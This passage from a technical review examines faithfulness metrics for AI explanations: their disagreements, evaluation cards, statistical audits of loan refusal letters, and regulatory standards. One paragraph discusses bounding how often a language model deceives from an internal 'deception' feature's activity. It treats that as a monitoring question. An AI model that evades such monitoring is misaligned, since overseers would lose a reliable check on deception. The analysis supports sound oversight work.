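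On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, a metric similar to the deletion curve, scored 0.698 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.480. The table breaks these scores down, averaging over the tests that disturbed the inputs and those that disturbed the weights. It also includes the entropy metric, which measures simplicity, and, for comparison, the values expected from a metric that returns random numbers. The benchmark ranked three explanation methods, so random numbers would preserve a method's rank a third of the time.

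| Metric | Small: p-value | Small: same rank | Large: 1 − p-value | Large: worse score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.698 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.480 |
| Entropy | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.562 |
| Random numbers (expected) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.458 |

Faithfulness correlation did barely better than random numbers would, possibly because it relies on a random sample of feature subsets, which adds noise. Hedström and colleagues point to the well-documented sensitivity of faithfulness metrics to their settings.

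The overall score is hard to interpret because it includes averaged p-values. Hedström and colleagues say that a good metric should score close to 1. But if small disturbances have no systematic effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A metric that did everything else perfectly would then score (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875. Pixel-flipping's score is a little over half of the way from the score for random numbers to 0.875, and faithfulness correlation's is about 5 per cent of the way.

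A low p-value can also come from a harmless change. Small disturbances never altered the ranking by entropy, yet the average p-value was only 0.20, probably because many scores shifted slightly in the same direction. With enough images, even a tiny such shift is statistically significant. Reporting the size of the shift relative to the gaps between explanation methods would be more informative.

The components for large disturbances depend on the questionable assumption that explanations get worse when the network or the input changes drastically. Faithfulness is relative to the model being explained, so an explanation can change with the model and remain faithful. Suppose the loan formula is s = 0.1 + 0.6·salary + 0.3·record, and a disturbance changes it to s = 0.1 + 0.1·salary + 0.8·record. For an applicant with all three features, the Shapley values change from (0.6, 0, 0.3) to (0.1, 0,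 0.8). Both attributions are exactly right and have an infidelity of 0, but MetaQuantus would count the unchanged score as a failure to react. A fairer test would keep the model fixed and replace the explanation with a random one, which any faithfulness metric should rate as less faithful on average.

The pointing game, which checks whether the highest attribution falls inside the true region, reacted least. After large disturbances, its scores got worse in only about 11 per cent of cases. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to large target regions, which even a poor explanation can hit. Ties probably contribute too, because the pointing game records only hits and misses, and an explanation that missed at the start can't get a worse score.

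In each pair of metrics for the same property, the metric that was better on ImageNet was generally also better on the three other image datasets.

### Correlations between metrics

If two metrics measure the same property, explanations that score well on one should usually score well on the other. Tomsett and colleagues tested this by correlating scores across images, separately for each attribution method. The correlation between the single-pixel metric and AOPC with the most relevant pixels replaced first ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the size of the gradient. Even with the same metric and the same pixels, scores from replacing pixels with average colours and with random colours correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

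AOPC has two versions: one changes the most relevant pixels first, so a high score is good, and the other changes the least relevant first, so a high score is bad. For SHAP, the correlation between the two was 0.77. If this was computed from raw scores, it indicates disagreement, because the images where SHAP did well on one version tended to be those where it did badly on the other. A likely reason is that the network's confidence in some images collapses whichever pixels change, which raises both scores. AOPC would then partly measure the fragility of the classification rather than the quality of the explanation.

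Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) found more agreement among metrics in *DocXEval*. They applied 13 explanation methods to four models that process documents such as receipts and forms, and ranked the methods on 17 metrics across eight datasets. AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, Faithfulness Estimate and the area between two removal curves correlated strongly with one another. Infidelity and monotonicity didn't correlate with any other faithfulness metric, and Saifullah and colleagues judged both unreliable.

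Monotonicity is a yes-or-no metric. An explanation fails if the output ever moves in the wrong direction as features change in order of importance. A little noise can cause this, so explanations failed most of the time. Infidelity gave almost identical scores to every method except the two based on attention. When a metric hardly distinguishes between methods, its ranking of them is mostly noise, so the lack of correlation doesn't show that infidelity measures a different property. Saifullah and colleagues also used a version of infidelity that adds noise to the inputs, so their finding may not apply to versions that remove whole features.

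The agreement among the other metrics is weaker evidence of validity than it seems. They all used the same feature groups and baseline values, so unfamiliar inputs could have distorted them all in the same direction. Occlusion, which Saifullah and colleagues consider the most faithful method overall, also replaces groups of features with those baseline values. Its similarity to the metrics may explain some of its success, as with Feature Ablation in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark.

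The two studies also measured different kinds of agreement between metrics. Suppose one metric scores method A at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on three images and method B at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Another scores A at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and B at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both metrics score A above B on every image, so they rank the methods the same way, as Saifullah and colleagues' metrics largely did. Within each method, however, they rank the images in opposite orders. A lender that wants to pick out its worst explanations for human review needs metrics that agree within one method, and Tomsett and colleagues found that kind of agreement lacking.

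### What disagreement means

One interpretation is that faithfulness metrics all measure the same quantity and disagree because of measurement error. The effect of replacement colours supports this, because the evaluator's choice of colour is irrelevant to people who use the explanation. Gomez and Mouchère provide further evidence. They trained image classifiers on masked images, on images altered to fool the network, or on both, and also tried a training objective that discourages overconfidence. They compared the resulting alphas with those for ordinary training, using 12 attribution methods and eight metrics. They report significant improvements, whose size depended on the metric, the dataset and the attribution methods.

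If rankings become more consistent once a model is trained on masked images, unfamiliar inputs probably caused some of the inconsistency. But the training also changes the model, and the new model may simply be easier to explain. Where measurement error is the problem, the remedy is to take more samples, fill the masked regions with content the model can handle, and check that the metrics then converge.

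Measurement error can also lower the correlation between metrics that measure the same property. The highest correlation expected between two noisy measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two metrics that each have a reliability of 0.5 would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.5 even if they measured the same thing. A low correlation is not enough to show that two metrics measure different properties.

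Still, error can't explain every conflict. The reversals on the loan model came from exact calculations on a formula that gives sensible scores for every input, so there was no noise to reduce.

Tomsett and colleagues suspect that the metrics they tested measure different concepts under the same name. The results for stated reasoning fit this interpretation. Step removal tests whether the answer depends on the text, while the human labels concern whether the text describes how the model reached its answer. If the properties differ, an evaluator should name them separately and report both scores. An average would describe neither, and better sampling wouldn't make the scores agree.

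Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that faithfulness is a single requirement with an incomplete definition, because an attribution or rationale can be read as different claims about the model. The eight metrics they rewrote in a common form all test such a claim using the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, and differ only in choices the definition leaves open. On this view, no metric is correct for every purpose, so users have to choose one that suits the explanation's purpose and justify that choice.

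Their study of US refusal letters shows how an explanation's purpose can narrow the options. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, which favours taking the baseline values from an approved applicant. It should also help applicants see where they fell short. One method in the official guidance compares the applicant with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score. These points support a baseline just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a baseline, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. The same considerations don't settle how to divide credit between factors that act together.

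Shanklin and colleagues argue that all the metrics share one standard, but this conclusion follows partly from their method. Their common form admits only metrics that judge an explanation by the model's scores on altered inputs, so every metric that fits it shares that standard. They acknowledge that others might hold a rival view, such as that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation, but a metric based on that view could not have entered the comparison. Their account is convincing for removal metrics applied to attributions and rationales, which is the scope they claim, but it doesn't show whether metrics for circuits or stated reasoning share the same standard.

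Shanklin and colleagues accept that more than one of these causes can operate at once. An evaluator can partly separate them by experiment. If the ranking changes with the random seed or the replacement colour, at least some of the disagreement is error. If two metrics still conflict on a small model where both can be computed exactly, more samples won't help, and the evaluator has to decide what the explanation should claim. The choice of baseline is usually a technical detail for a photograph, but for a refusal letter it determines whom the applicant is compared with, and therefore what the explanation claims.

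### Evaluation cards

Researchers often leave these choices unrecorded. In eleven surveys of explanation metrics published between 2021 and 2025, Gipiškis and Kurasova identified five recurring problems:

- Authors introduce metrics without saying which property they measure.
- They report results without the conditions under which those results hold.
- Few test a new metric's sensitivity or stability.
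- They rarely acknowledge or interpret conflicts with other metrics.
- Many provide no code.

A survey by Pawlicki and colleagues identified close to a hundred metrics and found papers that used the same name for different calculations and different names for the same property. Coroama and Groza found that many proposed metrics had no implementation. The most recent survey, by Dembinsky and colleagues, sorted metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups by similarity. This evidence comes from published papers, so it shows that many metrics lack validation, not that they would fail it.

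Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that anyone who introduces a metric should also publish an evaluation card, a form with twelve fields in four parts:

- Identity covers the metric's name, the properties it measures, and whether the evaluation relies on computation, ordinary people or experts.
- Scope covers the type of model, data and explanation, and the metric's assumptions.
- Validation covers available code, evidence of sensitivity and stability, ways to game the metric, and known failures.
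- Relationships cover similar metrics, how to handle conflicts with them, and remaining limitations.

Their sample card describes the deletion curve. Its validation entry states that the score is highly sensitive to the replacement value. Its conflicts entry recommends deletion over insertion when the purpose is to find the features a model needs in order to work, as in a safety audit. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to justify choices like this, and the card includes a place to do so.

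The sample also reveals a gap in the form, which has no field for whether higher or lower scores are better. The sample includes a warning that methods that exploit unnatural-looking inputs could get a "high" score. But the loss of confidence they cause reduces the area under the deletion curve, and a smaller area is better. A reader who looked for large areas would therefore watch for the wrong explanations. A lender that adopts the form could add this field, along with fields for the metric's alpha on the lender's own applications and the score that a random explanation receives.

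Gipiškis and Kurasova describe the card as a minimal standard that doesn't settle which properties explanations should have. They suggest that workshops adopt it first, and that language models draft the factual fields while authors fill in those that need judgement, such as gaming risks and known failures. They haven't tested whether cards improve evaluation, but an auditor who finds the validation field empty would know to test the metric before relying on its scores.

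## From metric scores to an assurance claim

Suppose a lender has tested a faithfulness metric and wants to claim that at least 95 per cent of its refusal letters explain the refusal faithfully. Evaluations usually report an average score rather than the share of letters that are faithful, and the average can be high even when many letters are unfaithful.

### Averages and pass rates

Suppose the metric scores letters from 0 to 1, and the lender treats 0.8 as a pass. An auditor scores 10,000 letters and gets an average of 0.90. Every letter could have scored 0.90 and passed, or nine in ten could have scored 1.0 and the rest 0. In the second case, the standard deviation would be 0.3, the standard error 0.3/√10,000 = 0.003, and the 95 per cent interval for the average 0.894 to 0.906. The auditor would have a precise estimate of the average even though a tenth of the letters had failed.

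There could be even more failures. If the average is m and the pass mark is t, the share of letters that fail can come close to

(1 − m)/(1 − t)

If the average score is 0.9, up to half the letters (0.1/0.2) could fall below the 0.8 threshold. This would happen if half scored just under 0.8 and the rest scored 1.0. The average would have to be at least 0.99 to guarantee a failure rate of at most 5 per cent, so counting the letters that pass is more practical.

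### How many letters to check

If exactly 95 per cent of the lender's letters were faithful, 59 letters drawn at random would all pass with probability 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. If the true rate were lower, this would be even less likely. So 59 passes without a failure support the claim at 95 per cent confidence, while 58 fall just short. If the auditor allows up to k failures, she needs the smallest sample size n for which

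Σ C(n, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05

where i runs from 0 to k and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i letters from n.

| Failures allowed | Letters needed | Chance of success if 99% of letters are faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

The confidence level describes how often the audit would accept a false claim. It isn't the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. The last column shows that small audits often reject good systems, so a lender with good letters has a reason to pay for a larger sample.

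The auditor has to choose a row before she starts. Suppose she checks 59 letters, finds one failure, and then checks 34 more to try to meet the standard for 93. A lender whose true rate is exactly 95 per cent then has two chances to pass, and the probability that she accepts its claim rises from under 5 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

### Correcting for the metric's mistakes

So far, a pass has counted as proof that the explanation is faithful. Real metrics make mistakes. Let a be the share of unfaithful explanations that the metric flags, and b the share of faithful ones that it flags by mistake. If a share u of all explanations is unfaithful, the metric flags a share

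q = a·u + b·(1 − u)

and therefore

u = (q − b)/(a − b)

The auditor can estimate a and b from tests with known answers. Suppose the metric flags 60 per cent of unfaithful explanations and no faithful ones. If it flags none of 59 letters, she can conclude that it would flag at most 5 per cent of all letters. The share of unfaithful letters could still be as high as 5/0.6 = 8.3 per cent. To conclude that this share is at most 5 per cent, she needs to show that the metric would flag at most 3 per cent of all letters, which takes 99 letters without a flag.

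When b is uncertain, assuming it is zero is the cautious choice, because subtracting false alarms lowers the estimate of u. The value of a is uncertain too. If it comes from a test in which the metric caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95 per cent lower limit for a is about 47 per cent, and the limit on unfaithful letters rises to nearly 11 per cent. Either limit could be wrong, so the guaranteed confidence in the result falls to 90 per cent. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than those that occur in real letters.

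The correction fails when a equals b. A metric that flags 30 per cent of both unfaithful and faithful explanations will flag 30 per cent of the letters whatever the true share is. The formula then divides by zero, and checking more letters doesn't help. A metric only slightly better than chance is nearly as bad. If a is 35 per cent and b is 30, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimate of u by 20 points.

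In principle, a lender could reverse the scores of a metric that does worse than chance. The lender would first have to show that reversing them works for its own model, since the filler-token metric worked for one language model but ranked explanations in the wrong order for another.

An auditor can quickly check a metric by testing it on random explanations. Suppose each letter names one of ten factors, exactly one of which is right. If the auditor replaces the named factor with a random one, the letter will be wrong about 90 per cent of the time. If the metric flags 45 per cent of these letters and never flags a correct one, it catches half of the errors, even though they are crude. If it flags random letters no more often than real ones, a pass is not evidence that a real letter's explanation is faithful.

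The same correction applies to the evidence about internal features that some developers cite in safety reports. Suppose a developer reports that a feature associated with deception stayed inactive in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations. With 95 per cent confidence, the feature would be active in at most 0.3 per cent of such conversations. If it is active in 60 per cent of deceptive conversations, then at most 0.5 per cent of all conversations are deceptive, but if it is active in only 10 per cent of them, the limit is 3 per cent. Without an estimate of how often the feature is active during deception, the result can't be used to set a useful limit on how common deception is.

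### Related letters and repeated attempts

The figure of 59 holds only if each letter adds independent information. Suppose an auditor takes ten letters from each of six branches, and each branch uses its own template, so that all its letters pass or fail together. Her sixty letters then amount to only six independent observations. If 95 per cent of branches had sound templates, six randomly chosen branches would all pass about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶), so a clean result is weak evidence. Drawing letters at random from all those the lender sent in a given period avoids the problem for that period, but the result may not apply to a template introduced later.

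A claim about all letters can also be true when the failures all fall on one group. If 4 per cent of letters go to self-employed applicants, all of those could be wrong while 96 per cent of all letters are faithful. A random sample of 59 letters would include about two or three of them. To make the same claim about self-employed applicants, the lender needs a random sample of 59 of their letters.

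Trying several metrics and reporting the one that passes makes a false claim more likely. If ten metrics gave independent results, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly supporting the claim, at least one would do so about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Reducing the chance for each metric to 0.5 per cent keeps the overall risk below 5 per cent, even if the metrics are correlated, but each metric then needs 104 letters without a failure. A lender that commits to passing all ten needs no correction, because each additional metric makes a false pass harder. Trying several baseline values with one metric and reporting the one that passes creates the same problem.

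The lender also has to set the pass mark before anyone sees the audit scores. Otherwise it could choose a mark that 95 per cent of the letters exceed, and any system would pass. The mark should be based on cases with known answers or on the consequences of a bad letter for an applicant.

A system can also use a threshold to decide which explanations to release. Stradiotti and colleagues trained a classifier called REX to judge explanations from their attributions and their faithfulness and stability scores. If REX scores an explanation below the threshold, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the decision to a person. Across five datasets, REX's AUROC for separating good explanations from bad ones was between 0.67 and 0.99. The model's confidence in its predictions separated them less well. On data about sleep, its AUROC was 0.24, which means that confident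 predictions tended to have worse explanations.

Part of REX's lead comes from the test's design, because REX received the same faithfulness and stability measurements that Stradiotti and colleagues used to label explanations good or bad. The labels were also relative, since the least faithful tenth and the least stable tenth of explanations counted as bad however high their scores.

The paper suggests setting the threshold to withhold either as many cases as staff can handle or a share equal to the proportion of bad explanations in the training data. Both are sensible ways to manage a workload, but neither shows that the remaining letters meet a 95 per cent standard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 letters are unfaithful, and the system withholds 100 letters, of which 60 are unfaithful. That leaves 40 unfaithful letters among the 900 sent, or 4.4 per cent. The letters sent automatically would then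 meet the standard, but the lender would have to audit a fresh sample to establish this.

### After deployment

A claim about version 4 of the loan model lapses when version 5 replaces it. The claim can also become false while the model stays the same, for example if a new advertising campaign attracts applicants whose refusals the software explains badly.

One safeguard is to check 20 random letters a month. Suppose 1 per cent of letters are unfaithful at first and the checks are accurate. If the lender investigated every failure, it would have an 18 per cent chance of a false alarm each month. If it waited for two failures in a month, that chance would fall to 1.7 per cent. If the share of unfaithful letters then rose to 10 per cent, the two-failure rule would have a 61 per cent chance of detecting the change each month. A lender that can't accept several months of bad letters needs larger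 monthly samples.

### The assurance case

An assurance case sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. A pass rate is one piece of evidence. The lender's overall claim is that its letters give applicants the real reasons for refusal, and this depends on at least four narrower claims.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of "faithful" suits the letter's purpose | Legal analysis, tests with applicants | The baseline answers a different question |
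| The metric catches unfaithful letters | Known-answer tests, random letters | Real errors are harder to catch than planted ones |
| At least 95% of letters are faithful | Pass rate, corrected for the metric's mistakes | The lender chose the pass mark after seeing the scores |
| The result applies to letters going out now | Version records, monthly checks | The model or the applicants have changed |

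A strong result in one row can't make up for a weak one in another. If nobody knows how many unfaithful letters the metric misses, checking 10,000 letters instead of 59 adds little.

*Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, distinguishes validation from verification. Validation checks that the system meets its users' needs, such as a clinician's need for an explanation. Verification checks that the system produces the explanation as specified. A pass rate mainly supports verification. The first row of the table concerns validation, which is harder to quantify. Adel and colleagues note that ways of assessing explainability are not yet widely accepted, and that two clinicians can disagree about whether the same explanation is sound.

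Testing by third parties can provide independent judgement and expertise that the developer lacks, but it can also put data privacy and the developer's reputation at risk. For the lender, independence matters most in choosing the sample and the pass mark, because those are the choices through which an interested party could most easily influence the result.

### What standards and the EU AI Act ask for

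NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency. It lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, but leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement. NIST is now revising the framework.

The Playbook that accompanies the framework is more specific. In it, NIST advises organisations to test explanations for properties such as fidelity, consistency and robustness, and to ask users and affected people whether the explanations are accurate and clear. Its guidance on explanations sets no minimum score.

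Much of the Playbook's general advice on measurement addresses the statistical problems above. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, lists the Playbook's recommendations. Organisations should record the metrics they considered but didn't use, which would help an auditor spot a lender that had tried ten metrics and reported only one. They should also define acceptable limits, report uncertainty, use separate testing teams, and compare results before and after deployment. An organisation that set its limits too low could follow all of this advice and still have poor explanations.

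ISO/IEC published TS 6254, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, in September 2025. It describes explanation methods and helps organisations choose among them at each stage of a system's life, including a stage for evaluating the explanations. In a March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC defined "behavioural accuracy" as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. This is close to faithfulness, but the definition doesn't include a method for computing the match or a minimum acceptable level.

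The draft's definition of an explanation is also broad. An explanation can express the information on which the system based its decision, or information that would be sufficient to reach that decision, whether or not that information influenced it. If a model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but her debts alone would have justified refusal, a letter that cites only the debts could count as an explanation under the draft, even though it would not be faithful. A lender that cites the standard in its assurance case should therefore say which kind of explanation it provides.

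The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. It also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, but it sets no faithfulness metric or minimum score. Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that without standard metrics it will be difficult to ensure that systems comply. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

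### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law has a narrower and older requirement. Since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor that refuses a loan has had to state its principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The creditor must include every factor that was a principal reason.

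In 2022 the regulator issued a statement that the duty to give reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew the statement in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation stayed in force. A new rule in 2026 removed one test for discrimination and kept the duty.

Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind the duty. The first is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that creditors who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. A letter that gives an innocent reason in place of the real one defeats this purpose. The second is to show applicants where they fell short, so they can improve their applications or correct errors.

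The rules don't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. The official interpretation gives two example methods, which compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among either applicants who narrowly passed or all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons, as in this invented case.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
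| Credit history | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Debts | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Income | 25 | 45 | 40 |

The applicant falls furthest short on income (by 20 points) when compared with people who just passed, but on credit history (by 25 points) when compared with all applicants. An assurance claim that the letter names the main reason is therefore incomplete until the lender says which comparison it uses.

The procedure that the Wells Fargo researchers proposed, for which the bank later sought a patent, has four steps:

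1. Group related features into factors that a letter can name. Several measures of credit history might become one factor.
2. Choose an approved applicant, real or constructed, as the reference.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' risk scores among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these steps always choose the letter that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation. This version replaces groups of factors with the reference applicant's values. It then correlates the resulting fall in the risk score with the share of the letter's named factors that were in the group. If there are m factors and a group has g of them, the group's weight is proportional to

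1 / [ C(m, g) × g × (m − g) ]

With four factors, each group of one or three factors gets a weight of 1/11, and each pair gets 1/22. The table applies these weights to their example. Heavy credit use and a short credit history add 4 to the risk score only if they occur together, while delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factors named in the letter | Mean Shapley value | Correlation | Largest fall in risk from one correction |
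|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Credit use, delinquency | 2.50 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Credit use, inquiries | 2.25 | 0.51 | 4 |
| Credit use, credit history | 2.00 | 0.43 | 4 |

The correlation ranks the letters exactly as their mean Shapley values do, so no alternative can score higher than the procedure's choice. A bank that used this metric to compare its letters with the alternatives would have no independent evidence that its letters were better. The procedure's choice ranks lowest in the last column.

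Shanklin and colleagues find support for one of the procedure's choices, a reference applicant close to the passing score, but leave open how to treat factors that act together. Shapley values avoid counting a joint effect twice, but the rules don't require a letter to divide up the effect, since a creditor need not describe how a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues don't examine whether a correlation is the right way to combine the comparisons, so the bank would also have to defend using one.

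If the lender defines a faithful letter as one that names the factor whose correction would most improve the score, it can check each letter by recomputing the score with each factor corrected. If the model always returns the same score for the same inputs, this check makes no mistakes once the lender has fixed what counts as a correction. The lender can run it on every letter, so the calculation requires no sampling or adjustment for errors. The lender must still sample letters to check that the wording matches the factor. It must also argue that this factor is what the law means by a principal reason, and decide what to do when one correction has no effect unless the applicant makes another.

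### Whether regulators should require a score

Seth and Sankarapu argue for using metrics as a regulatory tool. Studies now use different metrics and settings, which makes their results hard to compare and lets developers choose the evaluation that suits them. Shared metrics would give regulators and developers a common basis for judging explanations. Seth and Sankarapu want researchers, companies and regulators to work together on metrics that resist manipulation and fit particular sectors, such as finance and healthcare.

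The manipulation they describe is also a reason not to rely on a required score. Developers can adjust an evaluation's settings until they get the result they want, or optimise explanations for a metric without making them more faithful to the model. They can also use specially constructed inputs to make explanations look robust when they fail in practice. A legal minimum would give developers a stronger incentive to do this. NIST's Playbook also warns that people can game or oversimplify measurements and come to rely on them in unexpected ways.

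When a lender optimises for a regulator's test, the harm depends on how closely the metric matches what the regulator wants. If the test recomputes the applicant's score with the named factor corrected, the lender will send letters naming factors that are more effective to correct. It might still name factors that applicants can't change, so the regulator would have to specify which ones count. If the test instead uses the area under a deletion curve, the lender can improve its result by naming features whose removal produces strange inputs, which doesn't help applicants.

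A regulator could standardise the audit without requiring a particular score. It could have an independent tester draw the sample, and require lenders to publish the metric's error rates, the baseline, every metric they tried and the results for each group of applicants. These rules would make it harder for lenders to select favourable results. The tester would also need to keep some cases secret, since developers can tune their explanations to any case they have seen. However, without a required score, a lender could honestly report that 30 per cent of its letters were wrong and still comply.

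A required minimum score seems workable for credit letters, because a regulator can define a useful correction and check it directly on the model. But for the reasons that language models write, no metric did significantly better than guessing on the multi-step questions in Zaman and Srivastava's tests, so a required score there would reward developers for results that provide little evidence of whether the reasons are faithful.
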